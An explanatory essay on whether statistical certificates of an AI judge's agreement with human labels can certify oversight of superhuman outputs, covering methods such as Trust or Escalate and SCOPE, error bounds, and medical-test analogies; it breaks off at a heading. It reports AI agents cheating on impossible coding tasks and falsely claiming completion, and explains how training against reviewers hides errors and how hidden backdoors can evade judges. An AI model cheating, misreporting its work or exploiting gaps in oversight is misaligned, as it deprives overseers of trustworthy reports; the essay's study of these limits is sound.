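# Can guarantees of agreement with humans certify the oversight of superhuman AI outputs?

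## How an AI judge is certified to agree with people

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. To find out which of two chatbots writes better summaries, a developer can pay people to read thousands of pairs, or ask a strong model to pick the better summary in each pair. The second method is far cheaper and has largely replaced the first. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a test of a commercial judging service, describes language-model judges as the default for evaluating open-ended behavior, because human raters do not scale. Developers also train models on judges' verdicts, so a judge's mistakes can affect the next model as well as a ranking.

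An agreement certificate is a statistical guarantee that, with high probability, an AI judge's verdicts that stand match human verdicts at a rate the developer chose in advance. Researchers disagree about what this guarantee is worth for outputs that people cannot assess themselves, and much of that disagreement depends on how the certificate is produced.

The human label of an item is the verdict a person gave it, or the majority verdict if several people did. Agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. This differs from accuracy, which is the share of items on which a verdict is true, whatever the label. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents know when not to act, three annotators and an AI judge each decided whether an agent had declined a task. The judge differed from the human majority on 4 of 200 responses, so agreement was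 98%. We can't tell from this count whether the judge or the majority was right about those 4.

Papers often treat accuracy and agreement as the same thing. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, reports 92.67% "accuracy" for its judge, but the figure is the judge's rate of agreement with human labels on 300 items. Accuracy can be higher or lower than agreement because human labels can be false. The label error of a set of items is the share of its labels that are false. A shared error is an item on which the judge's verdict matches a false label, and it counts as an agreement.

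For the purposes of oversight, an output is superhuman if the available people cannot reliably judge whether it is correct. This depends on who is available. A long proof in a narrow specialty may be superhuman when the judges are crowdworkers, even if a dozen mathematicians who were not hired could easily check it.

### From a confidence score to a certificate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out the procedure that later papers build on. Their judge picks the better of two candidate answers to a query, and each verdict comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$, the verdict stands and the item is accepted; otherwise, the judge abstains. The procedure is used to choose $\lambda$. Coverage is the share of items that the judge accepts.

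The simplest confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to its own pick. Jung and colleagues found it badly inflated. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers to instructions, the average gap between confidence and actual agreement with people was 0.217. Their replacement, which they call Simulated Annotators, puts five example preferences from one real annotator into the prompt, reads off the model's probabilities, and repeats this with examples from four other annotators. The score is the averaged probability of the favored answer:

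$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p\,(y \mid x, \text{examples from annotator } j)$$

It drops when the five prompts lead to different answers. The gap shrank to 0.095, but examples with random labels alone reduced it to 0.113, so most of the gain on this dataset did not come from imitating particular people. It presumably came from averaging over varied prompts.

The certificate holds whichever score the developer picks. But a poor score reduces coverage, because the developer must set the threshold very high to make disagreements rare.

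Next comes the calibration set, a few hundred items that carry human labels and come from the same source as the items the judge will later grade. The developer runs the judge on all of them. For any threshold there are then two counts: $n$, the calibration items whose confidence reaches it, and $k$, the disagreements with the human label among those $n$. The ratio $k/n$ is the observed disagreement rate. It may flatter the judge, because a different few hundred items would have given a different ratio. So the procedure replaces it with an upper bound, the largest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing so few disagreements:

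$$\hat{R}^{+}(\lambda) = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n, R)$ is the number of disagreements in $n$ independent items when each item has probability $R$ of being a disagreement, and $\delta$ is a small probability that the developer fixes beforehand.

If a threshold accepts 200 calibration items and 12 of them are disagreements, the observed disagreement rate is 6%. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 200 would show 12 or fewer disagreements only about 3% of the time. That is less than $\delta$, so a true rate of 10% is ruled out. At lower rates, 12 or fewer disagreements become more likely, and the probability reaches 10% at a rate of about 8.8%, which is the upper bound. The threshold therefore passes for a developer who wants 90% agreement, and so tolerates a disagreement rate $\alpha$ of 0.10. It fails for a developer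 who wants 92%, even though observed agreement was 94%.

The judge would still pass the 90% target with at most 14 disagreements in 200. Sample size also matters a good deal, because 3 disagreements in 50 is the same 6% but puts the upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 13%.

The developer wants the most lenient threshold that is still safe, but testing many thresholds raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, which makes every test much harder to pass. Jung and colleagues instead use fixed-sequence testing, in which the developer tests thresholds in a set order from strict to lenient, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last threshold that passed.

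This needs no correction, and the reason is short. Suppose that some thresholds in the sequence are bad, meaning that their true disagreement rate exceeds $\alpha$. One of them comes first in the order. Its position depends on the judge and on the population of items, and the luck of the sample has no influence on it. The procedure can only end on a bad threshold if it passes that first one, and the binomial bound allows this with probability at most $\delta$. (In practice the sequence has to start at a threshold that accepts at least 22 calibration items when $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1. With fewer, even zero disagreements leave the bound above 10%.)

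The theorem that results has two layers of probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold $\hat\lambda$ satisfies

$$P\big(\text{verdict} = \text{human label} \mid c(x) \ge \hat\lambda\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is the disagreement rate tolerated among accepted items, and $\delta$ is the chance that the certificate is false because the calibration set overstates how often the judge agrees with people. At $\delta = 0.1$, up to one calibration set in ten can yield a false certificate, and we can't tell which from the set alone. The certified agreement rate is an average over all accepted items, so a judge could match people on 99% of travel questions and 75% of arithmetic questions and still hold a valid 90% certificate if travel questions are common enough. The certificate does not cover items on which the judge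 abstains.

When a judge abstains on an item, escalation passes it to a stronger judge or to a person. Jung and colleagues chain three models from cheap to expensive and calibrate each one only on the items that the earlier ones left undecided. To keep the overall failure chance at $\delta$, they allow each model a failure chance of $\delta/3$. In the worked example, this lowers the allowance from 0.1 to about 0.033, so a model can have at most 12 disagreements in 200 and still pass the 90% target.

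These guarantees assume that the calibration items and new items are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. If the two sets were shuffled together, nothing about an item would show which set it came from. The binomial bound needs the slightly stronger assumption that the items are also independent draws. If the new items differ in kind from the calibration items, the theorem doesn't apply to them.

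### Results with the models of 2024

Jung and colleagues tested the chain with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. These models are long obsolete, so the results are useful for showing how the method behaves rather than how good a judge can be. They used 500 calibration items, set $\delta$ to 0.1, and repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. A run succeeded if agreement on its accepted test items reached the target.

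On summaries of online posts, with a 90% agreement target, the chain covered 55.7% of items and met the target in 90.8% of runs. On chatbot comparisons, with an 85% target, it covered 63.2% and met the target in 91.0% of runs. Both success rates are consistent with a $\delta$ of 0.1, which allows up to 10% of runs to fail. GPT-4-turbo without abstention reached neither target in any run. A more informative comparison removes only the upper bound and picks the threshold at which the raw disagreement rate on the calibration set falls below $\alpha$. With GPT-4-turbo as the only judge, this method covered 57.7% of the summaries, slightly more than the full procedure, but met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

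The conference submission of *Trust or Escalate* also gives the spread over the 1,000 runs, and the price of a stricter target.

| Target agreement | Summaries: coverage | Summaries: lowest and highest agreement | Chats: coverage | Chats: lowest and highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.9% | 79.1% to 84.4% | 79.1% | 79.2% to 83.1% |
| 85% | 67.6% | 84.2% to 88.8% | 63.2% | 84.3% to 87.3% |
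| 90% | 55.7% | 88.6% to 92.4% | 48.1% | 89.0% to 92.0% |
| 95% | 28.9% | 94.0% to 96.6% | not reported | not reported |

The runs that failed fell short by at most 1.4 points. All the runs reshuffle the same datasets, so they test the statistics well but provide only weak evidence of how the method would perform on new data. Several annotators labeled each summary pair, and the majority verdict was used, but only one person judged each chat pair. The chat certificate therefore guarantees agreement with a single user's preference.

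To see which items the judge accepts, Jung and colleagues collected new verdicts on 600 chat comparisons, three to five per item, from crowdworkers who had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a short qualification test. The share of annotators who sided with the majority averaged 0.902 on accepted items and 0.815 on items where the judge abstained. Answer length and word overlap between the two answers did not differ significantly between the groups. The judge tended to abstain where people disagreed more, as intended for a score meant to predict agreement with people. This also means that the accepted items lean toward those that people easily agree on.

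Jung and colleagues ran one test of what happens when exchangeability fails. They split the chat data so that no chatbot appeared in both the calibration set and the test set. At a 90% target, coverage fell from 48.1% to 31.8%, but the success rate held at 90.7%. This is reassuring for a developer who calibrates on last year's chatbots and wants to grade this year's. But the shift was mild, because the questions in both sets came from the same platform and the labels from the same kind of user.

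### The successors of 2026

A later paper, *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), changes the statistics and the confidence score. AI judges often favor whichever answer comes first in the prompt, so *SCOPE* queries the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and averages the two probabilities it gives each answer. If the judge simply prefers the first slot, the average is near 50%, which counts as maximal uncertainty, and the judge abstains. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, this score ranked a judgment that agreed with people above one that disagreed 78% of the time, compared with 60% for Simulated Annotators.

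SCOPE also gives a weaker guarantee. Instead of using the binomial bound, it accepts a threshold if there are at most $\alpha n - 1$ disagreements among the $n$ accepted calibration items. In the example with 200 accepted items and a 90% target, that allows 19 disagreements where Jung and colleagues allow 14. The looser limit increases coverage, but the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets that might have been drawn, and no $\delta$ limits how often a particular set leads to a threshold that is too lenient. In the experiments at $\alpha = 0.10$, average disagreement was between 0.097 and 0.099, so close to the limit that many single runs may well have exceeded it. Coverage on MT-Bench ranged from 24.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters to 54.3% for one with 70 billion.

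Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, study the case where a judge must pick the best of 5 to 20 answers. They first check how far down the judge's ranking the human choices fell in a calibration set, and use this to set a shortlist length that contains the human choice with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A second step picks one answer from the shortlist or abstains, with a binomial bound that keeps disagreement within the shortlist to at most $\varepsilon$. If the shortlist also misses the human choice less often when confidence is higher, which they support with data but do not prove, overall agreement on accepted items is at least $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)$, or 81% when both parameters are 0.10.

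Li and colleagues tested this procedure with ten candidates and their strongest judge, a 120-billion-parameter open model. It covered 64% to 72% of items across four datasets and met the 81% target in 95% to 97% of runs. The one-step procedure with the same score met the target in only 72% to 79% of runs. They attribute the shortfall to the larger number of candidates, which means that high confidence no longer goes with low disagreement.

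There is reason to doubt that comparison. The argument for fixed-sequence testing does not depend on such a link, so losing it should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. The published figures are also inconsistent. For the one-step procedure on summaries, mean agreement was 85% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Runs with that mean and spread can fall below 81% at most about one time in six, but the reported failure rate is almost one in four. The two-step construction may still be better for long candidate lists, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

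A third successor, *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, trains a separate estimator to produce the confidence score, again so that the score tracks disagreement more closely.

All three still measure correctness against human labels. Badshah and colleagues call a verdict correct if and only if it matches the response that people preferred, so their "error rate" is the rate of disagreement with people. Some recent work, such as *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) on question answering, calibrates on factual answer keys instead. Jung and colleagues limit their claims to pairwise comparisons in domains where quality is subjective, and leave checking mathematical reasoning to future research. Li and colleagues caution that their guarantees are not "absolute correctness certificates" and that human oversight remains important when stakes are high.

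## Why the certificate inherits human error

An agreement certificate puts an upper limit on how often a judge's accepted verdicts differ from human labels. Someone who relies on the judge usually wants a limit on how often those verdicts are false. The two rates are equal if every label is true, but they can differ if some labels are false. In that case, according to the ceiling argument, agreement can never guarantee that a judge is more accurate than the people who supplied the labels. The first half of that argument concerns tasks that people can judge, but imperfectly.

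### Different truths behind the same records

Suppose that a developer has 200 accepted calibration items. The judge's verdict matches the human label on 190 of them and differs on 10, so observed agreement is 95%. Each verdict is a choice between two options, which means that in a dispute exactly one side is right. Here are four of the many ways in which the truth could be distributed:

| Where the truth lies | False labels | False judge verdicts | Judge accuracy |
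|---|---|---|---|
| Every label is true | 0 | 10 | 95% |
| The judge is right in all 10 disputes, and both are wrong on 20 other items | 30 | 20 | 90% |
| The judge is wrong in all 10 disputes, and both are wrong on 30 other items | 30 | 40 | 80% |
| Every label is false | 200 | 190 | 5% |

The developer's records, including the confidence scores, are the same in every row. A procedure that works only from those records must return the same answer in all four cases, so it cannot be right in all of them. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available data cannot determine it. The last row is absurd for any real group of labelers, but we rule it out from what we know about people, not from the calibration set.

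More data of the same kind doesn't help the developer learn which row is true. With 20,000 items, the developer would only know the disagreement rate more precisely, to within a fraction of a percentage point.

For many tasks, the item itself determines the truth. If a proof has a gap, it has that gap whatever anyone says about it, so the four rows can't all be possible for the same set of proofs. But to use this fact, the developer would have to work out from each proof whether it has a gap. The certification procedure doesn't do that, since it uses only the confidence scores, the verdicts and the labels.

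Medicine has the same problem, because researchers often compare a new diagnostic test with an older one that also makes mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong. Agreement will be poor whether the new test is better than the old one or just bad, and the agency sees "no statistical solution" for telling which is the case. Adding subjects does not reduce the bias from the older test's errors. For such comparisons, the agency asks companies to report "percent agreement" and to avoid the terms sensitivity and specificity, the standard measures of a test's accuracy.

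Having a reliable expert recheck only the 10 disputed items shows whether the judge or the labelers are right more often when they differ, and therefore which is more accurate. It doesn't show how accurate either is, because any items that both got wrong are among the 190 that nobody rechecked. The FDA rejects accuracy estimates made this way and wants a trusted verdict on at least some of the cases where the two tests agree.

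Asking more people about each item reduces the mistakes they make independently but not the ones they share. If five people each err on 20% of items independently, their majority verdict errs on about 6%. If all five hold the same misconception and it affects 20% of items, the majority errs on 20%, and the false labels are unanimous. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Correlation* that the usual measures of agreement between annotators assume random errors, which differ from one attempt to the next. Systematic errors recur, so they can count as reliability under these measures.

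### Bounds on the judge's error

The records do become informative once the developer has some outside knowledge of how often the labels are false. Let $d$ be the disagreement rate on accepted items and $e$ the label error on the same items. Let $b$ be the share of accepted items on which the label is false and the judge disagrees with it, so that the judge is right. Every accepted item then belongs to one of four cells:

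| | Label true | Label false |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | $1-d-e+b$ | $b$ |
| Judge wrong | $d-b$ | $e-b$ |

The bottom row contains all of the judge's errors. In its left-hand cell are the disputes that the judge loses, and in its right-hand cell are the shared errors. Adding the two gives

$$\text{judge error} = (d-b) + (e-b) = d + e - 2b$$

The certificate puts a limit on $d$, but the calibration set doesn't reveal $b$. Since the items counted in $b$ are both disagreements and false labels, $b$ can't be larger than $d$ or larger than $e$. Setting it to the smaller of the two gives the lowest possible judge error, and setting it to zero gives the highest:

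$$|d-e| \;\le\; \text{judge error} \;\le\; d+e$$

(The upper limit assumes that $d+e$ is at most 1. When there are more than two options, the judge and the label can also be wrong in different ways. This changes the formula for judge error, but both limits still hold.)

If a judge is certified at 95% agreement ($d = 0.05$) and 15% of the labels on accepted items are false, the judge is wrong on between 10% and 20% of those items. If its true disagreement rate is below 5%, its error rate falls in a narrower range within those limits.

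The upper limit $d+e$ is never smaller than $e$, so even a developer who knows the label error exactly cannot use agreement alone to guarantee that the judge makes fewer mistakes than the labelers. In the example, the judge could be wrong on only 10% of items while the labelers are wrong on 15%, but the same records are also compatible with a judge that is worse than the labelers.

A stricter certificate doesn't raise the ceiling. With label error held at 15%, the possible range of judge error depends on the target as follows:

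| Certified agreement | Possible judge error |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0% to 30% |
| 90% | 5% to 25% |
| 95% | 10% to 20% |
| 99% | 14% to 16% |

Raising the agreement target lowers the judge's highest possible error rate but also raises its lowest possible one. At 99% agreement, the judge gives nearly all the same answers as its labelers, so its error rate is almost exactly theirs.

The relevant $e$ is the label error on accepted items, which can differ from the label error on the whole calibration set. Jung and colleagues' judge tended to accept items on which people agreed. Labels on such items may well be false less often, but they could be false just as often if people agree because they share a misconception.

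*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the corresponding bounds for medical tests and proves that they are the narrowest the data permit. In its simplest example, a reference test is right for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, and a new test agrees with it 90% of the time. The new test's true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, which is also what the formula above gives for $d = e = 0.10$. Conventional studies treat the reference as perfect, and Obradović notes that under this assumption no new test can turn out better than its reference, whereas his bounds allow for that possibility.

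### Shared errors and the one-half condition

If the label error rate $e$ is larger than the disagreement rate $d$, the judge must share some of the human errors. The judge disagrees with people on only $d$ of the items, so it can reject false labels on at most $d$ of them and must agree with false labels on at least $e-d$. In the running example, that is at least 10% of all accepted items.

Suppose that 15% of the labels are false, and that a judge is right 95% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the labelers' mistakes. It would reject 95% of the false labels and 5% of the true ones, and so disagree with people on 18.5% of items. A judge that disagrees on only 5% of these items must be repeating human mistakes. It may have learned the same misconceptions, or the threshold may have kept the items on which it happens to share them.

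Agreement overstates the judge's accuracy unless the judge disagrees with at least half of the false labels. The judge's error rate is $d + e - 2b$, which is at most $d$ only when $b \ge e/2$. In the running example, the judge would have to reject false labels on 7.5% of accepted items, which is impossible because it disagrees with people on only 5%.

The condition also determines the direction of the bias. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the labelers' and it is right more than half the time, it rejects more than half of the false labels and is more accurate than its agreement rate suggests. If it repeats most of the labelers' mistakes, it is less accurate than that rate suggests. Both cases appear in the medical literature, and *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* warns that ignoring a reference's errors can lead researchers to overestimate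 or underestimate a new test's accuracy.

In the unfavorable case, which Obradović calls a "tendency to wrongly agree", the new test is at least as likely as not to make the same error whenever the reference is wrong. In his example with two figures of 90%, assuming this tendency for both sick and healthy people lowers the best possible accuracy from 100% to 90%, while assuming it only for sick people lowers the best possible accuracy to 95%.

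His main application shows how such a tendency arises. BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test, missed 15.4% of the people who had tested positive by PCR, the laboratory method used as the reference. PCR itself misses infections, mostly because the swabbed spot carries no virus. A rapid test that uses a second swab from the same spot will then usually miss the infection too. If PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, the same data imply that the rapid test misses between 20% and 23.9% of infected people. The regulator had required the test to detect at least 80% of infections. It detected 84.6% of those found by PCR, but under these assumptions it detected at most 80% of all infections.

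These rates are averages, and shared errors may be concentrated where they do the most damage. Suppose 3% of the programs a judge accepts as safe contain a well-hidden backdoor, and the labelers missed every one. These programs add nothing to the disagreement rate and only three points to the judge's overall error, yet the judge approves every program it was supposed to catch. For a related reason, the FDA discourages companies from reporting overall agreement by itself. The overall figure can be high even when a test rarely agrees with the comparator on positive cases.

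### The judge that is always right

If 15% of the labels are false, a judge that never errs will disagree with only those labels, so its agreement rate will be 85%. Among 200 accepted calibration items, it would disagree with about 30 labels, while Jung and colleagues' procedure allows 14 disagreements for a 90% target. The chance that it passes by luck is well below one in a thousand.

This assumes that the confidence threshold doesn't change the mix of accepted items. In practice, developers look for confidence scores that predict agreement with people, so a perfect judge with a good score would have low confidence where people are likely to be wrong. It could then earn the certificate by withholding its corrections. Out of 1,000 items with 150 false labels, it could accept all 850 items with true labels but at most 44 of the others, because a 45th would push disagreement above 5%. It would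 abstain on at least 106 items that it had judged correctly. If those items go back to people who judge as the labelers did, the final verdicts will contain at least 106 errors.

The same mechanism affects imperfect judges. When the judge corrects a false human label, the item counts as a disagreement, and the procedure is designed to keep disagreements out of the accepted set. When the judge makes the same error as the human, the item counts as an agreement and stays in. As the score gets better at predicting agreement with people, the threshold removes more of the judge's corrections, though it also removes many of the judge's mistakes.

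*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured a similar effect, using one language model's answers in place of human labels. The test used HELM, a collection of benchmarks with answer keys, so every model's true accuracy was known. Models more accurate than the reference model scored below their true accuracy, while less accurate models scored above theirs because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the reference model's mistakes. Scoring models against such a reference therefore shrinks the measured differences between them and lowers the best models' scores most.

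### What escalation adds

Sending doubtful items to people improves agreement, partly because the human label becomes the final verdict on those items. Agreement on them is then 100%, whether the person is right or wrong.

Suppose that the judge accepts 60% of items, with the same 5% disagreement and 15% label error as before, and that people decide the remaining 40%. These are the harder items, so assume that people err on 30% of them. Overall agreement is

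$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.97$$

The error rate of the whole system lies between

$$0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.18 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.24$$

A developer could report 97% agreement for a system that is wrong about a fifth of the time. If people decided every item, agreement would be 100% and the error rate would be 21%, the average of their two error rates weighted by the number of items. Escalation can still be worthwhile, because the judge might well have done worse than people on the 40% of items where it abstained. But the rise in agreement from 95% to 97% is not evidence of this, because escalating to people raises agreement however accurate or inaccurate they are.

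Escalating to a stronger AI judge changes the numbers, but the certificate still inherits human error because the developer calibrates that judge on human labels too. A panel of judges may add less information than its size suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found errors so correlated that ten judges gave roughly as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

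### When human preference defines the right answer

The argument so far has assumed that each item has a true answer that people can get wrong, but much of the work on AI judges does not assume this. If a company wants to know which of two chatbot answers its users prefer, the users' choice is the right answer by definition. Label error is then zero, the formula reduces to judge error $= d$, and the certificate's guarantee of agreement is also a guarantee of accuracy, with no limit set by human error.

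The papers that developed the certificates largely use these terms. Jung and colleagues describe evaluation by language models as "at best, an approximation of human judgement". Li and colleagues define the true label as the response that the human preferred, and add that checking factual claims may require changes to their procedure. The ceiling argument applies when someone uses a guarantee about preferences to answer a question of fact, such as whether a proof is valid or whether an agent ran the tests it reported. It does not dispute any of the papers' theorems.

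A single dataset can contain both kinds of question. For example, a user might compare two answers about combining medicines and pick the clearer, more confident one. If a pharmacist then pointed out that this answer leaves out a dangerous interaction, most users would say they had picked the wrong answer, not merely that their taste had changed. Their label recorded a preference, but it was also a failed attempt to get something right.

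For such items, one can define label error as the share of labels that people would reverse if they learned the relevant facts, and the same algebra applies. If users would reverse 15% of their choices, a judge certified at 95% agreement gives verdicts that those users would reject, once informed, on 10% to 20% of accepted items. The calibration set holds only their first choices, so estimating the share they would reverse takes a second round in which people judge again after someone has checked the answers.

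A defender of the preference view can reply that the company only wants to predict what users will choose today. That goal is coherent, and it makes label error zero even for the question about medicines. But the certificate then guarantees agreement only with users' first impressions, and a model trained on the judge's verdicts learns to produce answers that make a good first impression. This matters a good deal for advice and explanations, but hardly at all for poems or tone, where facts rarely overturn a preference.

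Preferences raise another difficulty because people disagree. If the developer cares about what most users prefer, a label from a single user, like those in Jung and colleagues' chat data, is sometimes wrong. On the items that their judge accepted, about 90% of annotators sided with the majority, so a single label would go against the majority on roughly one item in ten. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because with only three to five annotators, chance inflates the apparent majority. A judge that always picked the majority's favorite would reach only about 90% agreement with single labels. For a judge certified at 90% agreement, the bounds allow an error rate from 0% to about 20% against the majority.

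The lower end is more plausible here because one user's quirks have no obvious way to influence the judge's verdicts. The judge should therefore disagree with most labels that come from such quirks, so its agreement rate understates how well it tracks the majority. This makes single labels a milder problem than shared misconceptions.

Some items may have no single right answer, even as a matter of preference. Li and colleagues assume that every item has exactly one response that people like best, and Badshah and colleagues discard ties before calibrating. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 without abstention matched the human label on only 63.2% of items in Auto-J, a dataset that lets annotators declare a tie, and they suggest that the tie option may be the reason.

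People also disagree on questions that look factual. Elangovan and colleagues examined MNLI, a dataset in which five annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one part of the dataset, all five agreed on 58% of the items, four agreed on about a quarter, and fewer than four agreed on 16%. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, matched the majority verdict on 89% of the unanimous items, 78% of the items where four agreed, and 61% of the rest. Over all items, it matched 82%.

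Elangovan and colleagues warn that a weak judge can look as good as a person when human labels are split. If two annotators disagree, even a random third label can't agree with them less than they agreed with each other. They therefore recommend reporting results separately by level of human agreement. A developer could likewise calibrate certificates separately on unanimous items, where a disagreement is more likely to be the judge's mistake. The bounds on judge error would still apply there, with $e$ as the share of unanimous labels that are false.

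## Why tasks that people cannot judge leave nothing to calibrate on

The bounds on judge error require a human label on every calibration item and some outside knowledge of how many labels are false. On tasks beyond the labelers' ability, a developer lacks that knowledge and sometimes lacks the labels too. This is the other half of the ceiling argument. "People can't judge it" covers three different situations, and the certification procedure behaves differently in each.

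### Three ways to fail at labeling

People who know how to judge an item may still occasionally mislabel it because they rush or misread the question. These mistakes follow no pattern, so a second annotator usually contradicts them. The procedure runs normally, but an accurate judge disagrees with most of the false labels, so the developer gets a certificate that understates the judge's accuracy, or no certificate at all.

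For some purposes, this kind of noise does little harm. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) simulated an evaluator on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The evaluator gave the correct answer to only 60% of the questions and picked a wrong option at random for the rest. It still ranked language models almost perfectly, because random errors shrink the gaps between models' scores without changing their order.

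People may instead be confident and wrong in the same way. Suppose all the reviewers of a set of medical studies have wrongly learned that a certain statistical test suits a certain study design. Their labels on those studies will be unanimous and false. A judge trained on the same textbooks will repeat the mistake with high confidence, so the calibration set will show few disagreements. The procedure will then issue a certificate with good coverage, and the developer will have no way to detect the mistake from the records.

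The usual quality checks favor labels that reflect a shared misconception, because annotators who share it agree with one another. If the judge is right where the reviewers are wrong, its corrections look like mistakes, so the developer will suspect the judge.

People may also have no verdict to give. A mathematician who opens a 300-page proof in a distant field may answer "I don't know". Without a label, the item adds nothing to $n$ or $k$, the two counts used to compute the upper bound on disagreement. If all the items are like this, there is no calibration set, and a better confidence score can't replace it. If only some are, the developer can leave them out, but the certificate then covers only items that people can judge, because the others are not exchangeable with the calibration items. A good record on the items people can judge may or may not carry over to the rest.

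The developer could also insist on an answer. If the annotators then flip a coin, their labels match the judge's verdicts half the time, whether the judge is always right or always wrong. In a calibration set made up entirely of such items, practically every threshold fails, which is the right outcome. Mixed sets are more treacherous. Suppose that 10% of the accepted items carry coin-flip labels and that the judge agrees with people on 97% of the others. Overall agreement is

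$$0.9 \times 0.97 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.923$$

With 2,000 accepted items, this judge would comfortably pass a 90% target. But on the tenth of the items that were guessed, it could be right every time or never.

People don't often admit that they can't tell. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, 136 people judged whether AI had generated pieces of visual evidence, and they answered "unsure" in 146 of 2,720 responses (5.4%). A developer who relies on an "unsure" option to keep items people can't judge out of the calibration set may find that most of them get in with a definite label.

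### Tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describe where they expect confident, systematic error. They examine a leading proposal for making very capable AI safe, in which AI agents do a growing share of the safety research and people review the results.

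Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear criterion of success on which experts agree. A fuzzy task has no such criterion, though people may still judge it well. For example, everyone recognizes a picture of a bus, though nobody can write down exactly what makes the picture show one. Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks hard-to-supervise when people's judgment of the results is "systematically flawed".

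The main example is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI system is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can't measure this directly, because they would have to put the system where it could do serious harm and watch. They have to infer it from substitutes such as honesty tests, and then combine many results whose errors may be related. Ten papers that each find the system safe are strong evidence if they are independent, but little stronger than one paper if they all rest on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave. A reviewer could find no fault in any of the papers and still approve a badly wrong overall estimate.

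Human researchers make such errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous ether, a supposed medium for light waves, without evidence for it. Later experiments and theory corrected them, but in AI safety the correction might come only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors may be harder for reviewers to see in AI work than in human work. The most important one for certificates is optimization pressure. Developers train AI agents to produce work that people approve, which removes the errors people notice and leaves those they miss. Suppose that 20 of 100 outputs contain errors and reviewers catch 15 of them. If training eliminates those 15, the error rate falls from 20% to 5%, but the reviewers' catch rate falls from 75% to zero. A developer who measured label error before the training would then have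 the wrong figure.

AI agents may also make mistakes that no colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested. Some arguments may use concepts that people can't follow, so reviewers can't reach a verdict. Agents built from the same model will tend to make the same errors, and agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

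Bowkis and colleagues give reasons for this forecast but ran no experiment to test it. Mistakes that no person would make could just as easily be obvious, and they concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But the developers knew beforehand that these tasks had no honest solution, an advantage that a reviewer of open-ended research doesn't have.

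### What an evaluator cannot tell apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a formal version of the argument. The work is a single-author preprint from October 2026, but the result that matters here has a one-line proof that anyone can check. Let $P(s)$ stand for everything that an evaluator takes in about an item $s$. The verdict is then some function $g$ of $P(s)$, so

$$P(s) = P(s') \;\Rightarrow\; g(P(s)) = g(P(s'))$$

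In other words, an evaluator gives the same verdict on any two items that it cannot tell apart.

Suppose two requests each ask whether a program is secure. The programs differ only deep inside an encryption routine, in a way that this evaluator doesn't register, and only one is secure. The reply "secure" is therefore right for one program and wrong for the other. The evaluator has to accept it both times or reject it both times, so it judges one reply wrongly. Mahran states more generally that if a test depends on a distinction the evaluator doesn't draw, the evaluator wrongly accepts or rejects some reply.

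Guessing doesn't help, because an evaluator that accepts the reply with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ on the secure program and $1-p$ on the insecure one. It therefore averages one correct verdict per pair, the same as flipping a coin. Extra time or relabeling doesn't help unless it changes what the evaluator takes in. If such an evaluator labels many of these pairs in a calibration set, half of those labels are false, and a judge that can tell the programs apart will disagree with exactly that half.

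The theorem does not estimate how many such pairs a real task contains. It also concerns items that look identical to the evaluator, whereas superhuman outputs usually look different from one another. A reader may see that two programs differ in one line, and give them different verdicts, with no idea which one is safe. Mahran notes that telling items apart is necessary for competence but not sufficient. Much of the difficulty with superhuman outputs probably lies in evaluators' lack of competence, which the theorem does not address.

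### How many true labels a judge can save

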